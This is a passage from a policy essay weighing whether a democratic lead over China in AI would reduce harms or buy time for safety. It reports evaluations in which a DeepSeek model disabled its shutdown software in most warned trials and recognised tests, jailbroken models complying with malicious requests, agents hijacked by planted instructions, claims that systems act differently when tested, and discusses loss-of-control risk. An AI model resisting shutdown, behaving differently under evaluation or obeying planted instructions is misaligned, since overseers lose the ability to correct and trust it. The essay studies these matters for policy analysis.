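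He believes the United States does far worse on that test. He cites the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after September 11, the kidnapping of Venezuela's president and the threats to seize Greenland, and he finds nothing comparable in China's record. He also faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself, its rival thinks it is preparing to attack, and both arm further. The word "entente" reminds him of the alliances that turned a local crisis into the First World War. He wants Washington to work with Beijing on a common framework for AI and to strengthen the United Nations.

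Robinson is right that advocates often go straight from "China is authoritarian" to "China is a danger to us", and that the first doesn't imply the second. But his comparison of the two governments' records is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it covers what each did with the power it had, while the harm premise is about what a government would do with far more power than any rival. American strength may partly explain China's restraint, and China does have territorial claims on its neighbours. By the same reasoning, American conduct under an overwhelming lead is also hard to predict.

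Another reply is that repression in one country spreads to others. The companies in *AI-tocracy* became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports far more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other states to import it and to buy it from China, especially after unrest.

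An earlier version covered 1,636 facial recognition deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021, according to the summary *China is exporting its AI surveillance state*. In that version, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found no similar tilt towards autocracies in AI imports from the United States or in China's other high-technology exports. A version on the Brookings Institution's website, *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, adds that the pattern was strongest among buyers with unrest or little AI investment of their own.

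China's surveillance trade is therefore distinctive, but its effect on the buyers is less certain. Beraja and colleagues find that the imports "coincide with" a wider decline in political institutions, but a ruler planning a crackdown might well buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year. Democracies also sell such equipment. The export records behind *AI-tocracy* include a German company's security system for a Chinese bridge and Israeli software for Brazil's federal police.

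This partly answers Robinson. Chinese repression can harm people in other countries, but it does so through products their own governments chose to buy. Such sales aren't the aggression he asks about, so the claim of military danger needs separate evidence.

A democratic lead might not end the trade in surveillance technology. If American companies had better products and sold them to the same governments, the harm would continue with a different supplier. If they refused to sell, those governments could go back to Chinese suppliers. A lead would stop the trade only if the buyers depended on democratic suppliers for something essential, and those suppliers used that leverage.

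Language models could also spread Chinese censorship, though the evidence is uneven. In American government tests in 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. That looks more like an attempt to control a domestic audience than to shape opinion abroad.

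### From a better model to a stronger army

According to Anthropic, the People's Liberation Army, China's military, already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The army's strategists hope that "intelligentization" will help it catch up with and eventually surpass the American military. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, notes that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations of military ties. Buying AI for drone swarms is only weak evidence that the swarms work in combat. And since DeepSeek's models trail the best American ones, China's army evidently isn't waiting for a lead before it uses AI.

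Bauschard uses a term from competitive debating to call Amodei's version of the argument "an incomplete link chain". In Bauschard's account, Amodei reasons that China is authoritarian and might lead in AI, so it could dominate democracies, but he doesn't explain how the lead would produce the domination. To use drones in a war, a country whose models score higher on benchmarks would still have to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, make the components, generate the electricity, train the engineers, organise the units and move everything to where the fighting is. Bauschard also asks whether an AI advantage would work outside a benchmark, defeat the other side's countermeasures and outlast the next model release.

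This is a strong objection to the idea that being a few months ahead in models amounts to military superiority, but it isn't very reassuring about China. If factories and supply chains matter more than models, a country as good at manufacturing as China could field a better drone force than America's even with slightly worse AI.

Anthropic's claim that armed forces could put a new capability to use in weeks is most believable for cyberattacks, where the weapon is software. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the best American models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. In another test, models try to turn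 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

That is the kind of specific difference Bauschard asks for, but the evidence is limited because nobody was defending the simulated network. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a trailing model may already be good enough to succeed against small, badly defended targets.

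Anthropic's best example is its own Mythos Preview. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks without human help. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for some of them for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic gave selected partners access, and the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If China had been first, Chinese hackers could have used those flaws before anyone fixed them. This is the clearest harm that depends on who is ahead, and a lead of a few months would be enough to cause it.

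### Can a small lead become a large one?

The most ambitious reply to Bauschard is that powerful AI would speed up work on the things he lists. Anthropic expects it to shorten research in chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in models becomes a lead across military technology. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already helping Anthropic build its successors faster, and might be only a year or two from building the next generation on its own. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else.

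A little arithmetic shows why this could matter even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Let A(t) be the leader's capability at time *t*, and suppose the follower takes the same path L months later. The difference between them is

A(t) − A(t − L) ≈ L × A′(t)

where A′(t) is the speed of progress. If progress becomes four times as fast and stays there, a six-month lead is soon worth four times as much as before, although it is still six months. A gap that Bauschard could reasonably call marginal in 2026 might not be marginal in 2028.

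The reply is much stronger for research than for production. An AI system might design a better drone in a week, but the factory would still take longer to build, and the army would need time to learn how to use the drone. A follower can also shorten L by distilling or stealing the leader's models. So the argument depends on AI speeding up physical industry as well as science, and there is little evidence yet of how much it will.

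Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to sweep aside industry, energy and logistics, we should assume that the United States will still control it. He accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool of the state when discussing China. That is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei considers both that Chinese projects might have alignment problems and that they might avoid them. The weaker part of Amodei's argument is his confidence that American companies are preventing the same problems. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety.

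Bauschard also shares Triolo's fear that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American AI companies if it thought an overwhelming American lead was about to become permanent. The military argument survives if a small lead can grow quickly, but that speed would also give the follower more reason to act early.

### How safe are Chinese models?

Amodei also warns that Chinese developers would take less care. The figure advocates quote most comes from NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI gave DeepSeek's R1-0528 overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. The model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to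 follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their work. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

The difference is far too large to dismiss. But TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through the company's own service. The tests therefore excluded any filters on that service. This is a sensible way to study what a criminal could do with the model, but less so for judging how DeepSeek protects its ordinary users. The government also presented the results as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates".

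The US government hasn't tested Chinese models very regularly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI examined the original DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported results on capability and cost but not safeguards, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has closed the gap.

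Later tests of other Chinese models are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. It never refused during ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks but included no openly malicious request. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop such work either. Anthropic also cites an independent test from April in which Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, was far worse than American models at refusing requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

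A Chinese group, Fangcun AI, has tested DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash for a different danger, loss of human control. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 versions on several safety tests. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. That fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. DeepSeek didn't fund the work, and it is unusual for a Chinese group to criticise a Chinese model publicly in this way.

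Authoritarian government probably does not explain the weak safeguards. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), which tested requests about weapons of mass destruction, the worst model was a small one from the French company Mistral. Attacks on it succeeded 89 to 96% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 2 to 28% for Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's index gives failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and the American company xAI, and ranks Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud above xAI, although American companies hold the top four places. Some of the difference may come from disclosure, since Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, but disclosure is also part of safety. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

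Open release affects the risk of misuse more than the developer's nationality does. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, however good they are, so the risk depends heavily on how capable the best open-weight model is. If China led and kept publishing its weights, criminals could get the world's most capable model on the day it came out, whereas they would wait eight months for the same abilities if China trailed by that long.

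### How much a democratic lead would prevent

A democratic lead would do least about the harms with the best evidence behind them.

| Harm | Does China need a lead? | What a democratic lead would change |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of people in China | No. Police were buying facial recognition widely by 2019 | Very little |
| Sales of surveillance tools to other governments | No. A cheap product that works is enough | Something, if buyers depend on democratic suppliers who refuse to help |
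| Ordinary military use of AI | No. The army already buys trailing models | China's forces would have weaker tools, though perhaps more of them |
| First use of a new cyberattack ability | Yes, but a few months would do | Defenders could repair flaws first |
| Lasting military superiority | Yes, along with the industry to exploit it | Potentially a great deal, if AI speeds up industry as well as research |
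| Capable open-weight models with weak safeguards | No | The danger would arrive later |

The case for a democratic lead therefore rests mostly on the dangers of cyberattacks and lasting authoritarian military superiority. Cyberattacks are already a danger. Lasting superiority would be far worse, but the concern about it relies on forecasts about AI that nobody can yet check.

For people inside China, limits on compute might help more than an American lead in models. Reading a billion people's messages with a language model would take a great many chips every day, even with an old model. Export controls could make that more expensive even without widening the American lead, although the police would probably be among the first to get whatever chips China had.

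## Whether a lead buys time for safety

Many advocates of a democratic lead want to keep China from getting ahead because it could use AI for cyberattacks and to gain lasting military superiority. They also argue that a lead would make American AI safer. A company with a rival close behind can't easily spend months testing a model before release, and a government in that position will hesitate to pass rules that slow its own companies down. A comfortable lead would give companies more time to test and make governments more willing to regulate.

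Anthropic makes this claim fairly cautiously, saying that a neck-and-neck race "could" make safety work harder and less likely. It expects Chinese companies to feel the pressure as well as American ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was bolder in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead once AI began improving itself very quickly, and use the time for alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to.

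A lead helps with safety only if competition with China is what makes American companies hurry, the companies spend the time they gain on safety, and that time is enough.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the claim into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

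Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can only win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is also roughly what the gamble is worth to the rival, since a safe success counts for 1 and a disaster for 0. If the rival stands aside, it gets 1 − *e* when the leader's AI is safe and nothing when it isn't, which averages (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival is indifferent when

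*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*

The right-hand side is *s* − *es*, so Δ = *es*, and

*s* = Δ / *e*

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. The rival will undercut the leader if it is any more careful than this, and the leader takes unnecessary risks if it is less careful. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without writing out the algebra.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
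|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the rival would have to cut its safety to 0.05 to win, which would give it a 5% chance of a success worth 1. If it stands aside, it has a 25% chance of an outcome worth 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.05 either way.

In the model, therefore, a bigger lead makes the winner safer, but tripling the lead helps only slightly more than reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.3. This is a problem for advocates of a lead, because some policies that widen it, such as chip controls, probably also make the rivalry more bitter. If controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.3 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.67 to 0.5.

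The result is different if the two countries are already very hostile, because enmity has little room to rise. Starting from enmity of 0.8, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises safety from 0.25 to 0.4 even if enmity goes all the way to 1. So within this model, someone who thinks Washington and Beijing are already bitter enemies has good reason to widen the lead, while someone who thinks relations are still tolerable has good reason to be careful. It is hard to see how anyone would measure enmity to settle the matter.

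### How far to trust the model

The model is more believable about the direction of effects than about their size. For example, the formula gives a safety level of zero when there is no lead, but real companies in close competition do take some precautions. This mismatch arises partly because the model treats safety as only a disadvantage to a company. In practice, some safety work also improves the product, as when a company trains a model to follow instructions more reliably.

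In the model, there is also only one race with one winner, and a disaster harms everyone equally. Each team's capability is fixed from the start, so a team can't learn, steal or catch up. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

More surprisingly, disaster can be more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and their capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities, but 50% if neither team knows anyone's, including its own. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. By that reasoning, publishing estimates of how many months behind China is would be mildly dangerous, at least when the estimated gap is small.

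Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, finding that a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In Emery-Xu's summary, a race is safer when all states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. The 2013 model is about as decisive as a race can be, because the team with the highest score always wins. Whether countries are safer knowing each other's progress therefore depends on how much a slight lead in AI would raise the chance of winning.

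For judging the safety margin, the 2013 model's largest weakness is its assumption that the leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. This leader has no investors to please and no wish to get further ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thus take for granted that it will use its lead for safety, which many critics doubt.

### A rival that is behind but still capable

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, built a later model in which states can wait until they have learned to use a risky technology safely. Their results give less support to the idea that any increase in a lead is good.

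If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A lead is then safer than a tie, as Anthropic's argument requires. But if the states are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close to the leader, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the risk to both falls if it catches up. This is because a state level with its rival can wait and still hope to win, while one slightly behind may think a gamble is its only chance.

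That second case resembles the situation in late 2026, when China was six to nine months behind on broad tests, it had very good laboratories, and relations were poor. If the comparison holds, a small lead over a capable and hostile rival is the worst position. An advocate could fairly take this as an argument for a much larger lead, such as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, since a rival too far behind to win by gambling has no reason to gamble. But a policy that widened the lead only a little while increasing hostility could make things worse. Nobody knows how many months would leave China too far behind to win by gambling, because that depends on what a Chinese laboratory could achieve by cutting corners, not on its benchmark scores.

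The two models also differ on ties, which are always the most dangerous position in the 2013 model but can be safer than a modest lead in the later one. That difference is a good reason not to base a policy on either model alone.

Stafford and his co-authors also found that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can make states willing to use it when they would otherwise have held back, just as drivers may go faster when they have better brakes. The added use can cancel out the safety benefit or even increase the overall risk. A leader that used its lead for safety research might therefore gain less safety than it expected.

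### Nobody knows how to control what the winner builds

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks these calculations miss the main problem. In *The Hopium Wars*, from October 2024, he calls Amodei's entente strategy a delusion and the contest it would start a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he argues that both sides would lose this one as soon as either built AGI, because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

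His reasons are partly technical. Much of what companies call alignment trains a model not to produce harmful text, which in his view is different from training it not to have harmful goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and thinks research on controlling such combinations has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He doesn't believe companies that say they have a plan but must keep it secret from competitors, since a company that lost the race would still much prefer the winner's AI to be under control.

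Suppose the 2013 model is changed so that the best known methods can make a powerful AI safe only 30% of the time, however long a team spends applying them. With enmity at 0.8, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 would then raise safety from 0.25 to 0.3, instead of to 0.75, so most of the lead would add no safety.

One reply is that the time would go into finding better methods, not just applying the old ones, which is what Aschenbrenner had in mind. Whether a lead is long enough then depends on how hard the problem is. Two years would be plenty for a problem that takes 18 months to solve, but Tegmark writes that waiting another couple of decades for beneficial AGI would be worth it, and that is longer than any lead anyone has proposed.

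A lead could also be worth less once AI systems are doing AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A company with a one-year lead would then have one year to check a decade's worth of advances. AI could do much of the checking, but the company would have to trust the systems that most need to be checked. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare control to running a large institution that keeps drifting from its purpose, so they think it needs ongoing attention rather than a one-time solution.

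An extra six months of testing is much less useful if the model recognises the tests. Rendall and colleagues say the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. They also cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

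The evidence justifies a lot of alarm, but not Tegmark's certainty that winning is always as bad as losing. Rendall and colleagues, who share his worry, quote a 2023 review that concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none. In a survey of AI researchers that year, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

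### Comparing two bad outcomes

One of the first readers to reply to Tegmark thought the real disagreement was over which is more likely and worse, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. The government regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally bad whether or not China keeps control of it. If it cares above all about national survival, it will build one, because 10% is less than 20%.

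If Tegmark persuaded that government that the chance of losing control was 30% rather than 10%, it would hold back. A safety margin is supposed to bring that chance below 10%. But the 20% could change too, because an American project might well make China more likely to start its own.

The example also shows how competition makes people accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the physicists in charge, thought a risk of more than three in a million would be too much. A 10% risk is over 30,000 times as large. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept it anyway, following the logic of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

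### A lead worth attacking

In the 2013 model, the rival can either cut corners on safety or stand aside. A real government could also attack the leader's project, and the model's payoffs show why it might. With enmity at 0.8 and the leader's safety at 0.75, a rival that stands aside gets an average payoff of only 0.15. Even if the leader's AI were certain to be safe, that would rise only to 0.2, so a safer American AI does little to reassure a government that is mostly afraid of America winning.

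Katzke and Futerman turn this into an argument against racing. They think any race to superintelligence depends on the assumptions that the first country to build it would be able to overpower every other military, including nuclear forces, and that governments are rational and know this. They accept both assumptions and conclude that China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories.

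They see only a few ways for America to avoid this. China might not realise what is at stake, but then America would have nobody to race. America might try to hide the project, but its energy use, building work, supply chains and staff would almost certainly reveal it. Or China might leave the project alone because it thought it could win the race itself. But that would require a race so close that both sides put nearly everything into speed and left no margin for safety.

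Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American models, the lead will disappear, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

This is the most direct challenge to the safety margin, because it implies that any lead big enough to be useful would also give a rival reason to attack. The argument applies only to people who expect AI to bring sudden and overwhelming military power. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that America could keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. If AI changes armed forces gradually, as Jeffrey Ding expects, a 12-month lead wouldn't threaten China's survival, and Beijing would be foolish to risk a war over it.

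Anthropic's position falls between the two. The company denies that the competition has a finish line, but it expects a lead to compound, and its chief executive wants a coalition with "robust military superiority". The more decisive an advocate says the lead will be, the harder it is to explain why China would not try to prevent it.

### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

Hendrycks and two colleagues expect much the same reaction from China, but think it could prevent a catastrophe. They argue that no state will try to use AI to dominate the others if it expects them to wreck its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. One of the colleagues, Eric Schmidt, chaired the commission that in 2021 wanted America to stay two generations ahead in chips.

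The sabotage would start quietly, with spies finding out what a rival is building and insiders or hackers then spoiling its training runs, which are unpredictable enough that the victim may not notice. If that failed, the attackers would move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and as a last resort to missiles. These attacks are difficult to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

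"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes a US government project to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because China would see it coming and would fear both an American victory and an American accident. The paper supports competing in other ways, and recommends that America make more of its own chips and drones and keep close track of where advanced chips go. Under its plan, time for safety comes from a standoff that delays superintelligence for everyone, rather than from one country's lead.

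Rendall and colleagues doubt that attacks would come so readily. China and America both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over data centres that look harmless. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't risk much to prevent it. But this doesn't reassure Rendall and colleagues much. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win.

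The doubts make the threat of sabotage a poor way to keep the peace, because a threat that leaders may not believe doesn't deter them. But a country with a large lead is still in danger, and even a small chance of war between nuclear powers could easily outweigh the benefit of an extra year of testing.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to be able to see what the other is doing, through inspections if possible, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake. This also conflicts with the 2013 model, in which knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous. Both could be right, since openness might make cutting corners more tempting and surprise attacks less likely.

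### What winning alone is worth

Advocates sometimes answer all this by saying that a race is regrettable but unavoidable. Matt Sheehan's description of the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma suggests as much, because in that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. With their illustrative numbers, one side's payoffs look like this:

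| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table seems to list the payoffs for the two mixed outcomes in the opposite order from the usual one, but their text makes the meaning clear.)

Let *p* be the chance that the other side will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better when 10*p* is more than *p* + 1. This is true whenever *p* is above one in nine, so neither country would need to trust the other very much.

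The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing when the other side holds back. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect the winner to face an attack, a loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to seize power at home. If racing alone were worth 8, each side would hold back only if it saw more than a one in three chance that the other would too. If it were worth 12, each side would race regardless, and Sheehan's description would be right.

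The safety margin claim raises that number. A government that believes its lead will let it build superintelligence safely has less reason to hold back, even if its rival holds back. So confidence in a safety margin, whether or not the margin exists, can help move both sides from preferring restraint to refusing it.

### Do the leaders spend their lead on safety?

In its passage on safety, Anthropic worries about Chinese laboratories being close behind American ones. It doesn't mention pressure from other American companies, although several are also competing for the lead.

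In the 2013 model, when teams know each other's capabilities, adding more teams makes a disaster more likely because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. In that case, with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects had no chance of winning, but the model's result also applies to the handful of American companies that do.

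Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning can also be applied to each rival separately. Suppose the leading company is American, and is 0.6 ahead of its Chinese rival, with enmity of 0.8. If China were the only competitor, the leader's safety level would be 0.75. If a second American company is only 0.1 behind, with a milder enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25. Widening the lead over China would not raise it. A rule binding both American companies would help far more, provided they kept their lead over China.

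OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro about a month apart in early 2026. China was at least four months behind by Epoch AI's measure, so fear of being overtaken by China probably doesn't explain the pace. Competition with Anthropic and Google is a likelier reason. The fast pace is only weak evidence of carelessness, though, because frequent small releases may be safer than rare big ones.

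The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Selected partners got the model six weeks after Anthropic's own staff, and the company held back a wider release so that defenders could find and repair flaws first. scaling01's forecast put a Chinese equivalent about 11 months away at that point. Anthropic appears very much to have used part of its lead for safety, despite domestic competition.

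Yet in the same paper where Anthropic describes this, it calls 2026 "the breakaway opportunity for American AI" and expects a lead in compute to compound into a lasting lead in AI. A company can't use the same chips and the same months both to get further ahead and to check what it has already built, so any part of the lead that Anthropic uses for safety doesn't compound. The paper contains a good deal about building a lead but very little about when to start using it for safety.

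There is less support in Washington's record for the claim that a lead makes governments readier to regulate. If the claim is right, a president who is sure of being ahead should be fairly willing to accept safety rules. In September 2026 Trump wrote that America was "leading China, and all others", and also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also point to a drive to cut the federal workforce in early 2025, which targeted all probationary employees, including, by their account, most of the government's AI staff.

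An advocate could answer that a lead of several months is too short to ease the pressure on companies, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months would ease it. That is possible, but nobody has yet seen companies change their behaviour in this way. American companies had been ahead for years when the Future of Life Institute's panel gave them no better than a D+ for existential safety. Those grades are limited evidence, because Tegmark is connected with the institute and the companies might have done even worse in a closer race.

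A more useful test would compare how carefully American companies tested their models when China was 14 months behind and when it was four months behind. If they took more care with the bigger lead, that would be evidence for the safety margin claim.

### When the margin runs out

The race in the 2013 model ends when someone builds the first powerful AI. In reality, a Chinese laboratory would probably build something similar a year or two later, and that laboratory might be less careful. A careful leader therefore only postpones the danger unless something else changes in the meantime.

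Aschenbrenner hoped that America would use its lead to set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find this hard to believe. For this to happen, China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking first. America would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it and overthrow its government with tolerable losses. America would also have to want a safety regime once it no longer had a rival to fear.

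Anthropic makes the milder argument that talks with Chinese experts are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage, because a leader has more influence over how others behave. The leader may well have more influence, but a government that expects to be at another country's mercy is also likely to try to escape that position before it negotiates.

Rendall and colleagues would prefer the leader to share what it learns. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a laboratory that found a reliable way to align one would have strong reason to tell the others. America set a precedent during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

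A lead could help safety a good deal, because the country that first meets a problem is likely to be the first to solve it. But safety methods can also improve AI in other ways. Training on human ratings, for instance, began partly as safety research and made chatbots much more useful. A company that shared a method like that would also give away some of its lead.

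## How the race argument affects regulation at home

Anthropic expects a comfortable lead over China to make governments more willing to regulate AI. Critics think that arguing for a lead mostly has the opposite effect, because anyone who dislikes a proposed rule can say it would help China. They object to this line of reasoning:

1. China is close behind.
2. Safety rules slow down the companies that have to follow them.
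3. Chinese companies don't have to follow such rules.
4. So each new rule gives China time and makes America less secure.

When Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said America should beat China by innovating, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes other officials who go further. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to put AI into more of their systems, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

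Politicians who talk this way seldom say how much time a rule would cost. Suppose America is seven months ahead, which is Epoch AI's average since 2023. If a law required a month of testing before each release, the lead in released models would fall to six months and stay there, because a company can build its next model while it tests the current one. A rule that slowed the research itself would do more damage over time. If the lead is *L* months and the rule slows American progress by a fraction *s* while China continues as before, the lead after *T* months is

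*L* − *sT*

Whether a rule threatens the lead depends on how much it slows development. A 5% slowdown would take nearly 12 years to use up a seven-month lead, but a 50% slowdown would take only 14 months.

### The regulation sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest critique in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls the reasoning the "regulation sacrifice". In his account, its supporters believe that an extra month of speed always adds more to national security than oversight could add by removing dangers, so a country should "win first, tidy up later". Abiri doesn't dispute that national security matters or that countries compete, but he argues that deregulation could make a country more secure only if three assumptions were all true.

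One assumption of the race argument is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri's main evidence against this is Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Both gaps narrowed even though American AI attracted nearly 12 times as much private investment as Chinese AI in 2024. Abiri attributes this to quickly falling costs, laboratories publishing a lot of their work, and researchers taking what they know to new employers.

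These figures exaggerate how far China caught up. The best models were getting close to full marks on MMLU, so their scores were bound to converge. The American lead has been short, but Epoch AI has never measured it at less than four months. Still, Abiri's argument requires only that skipping safety work wouldn't make the lead permanent, and he is probably right about that.

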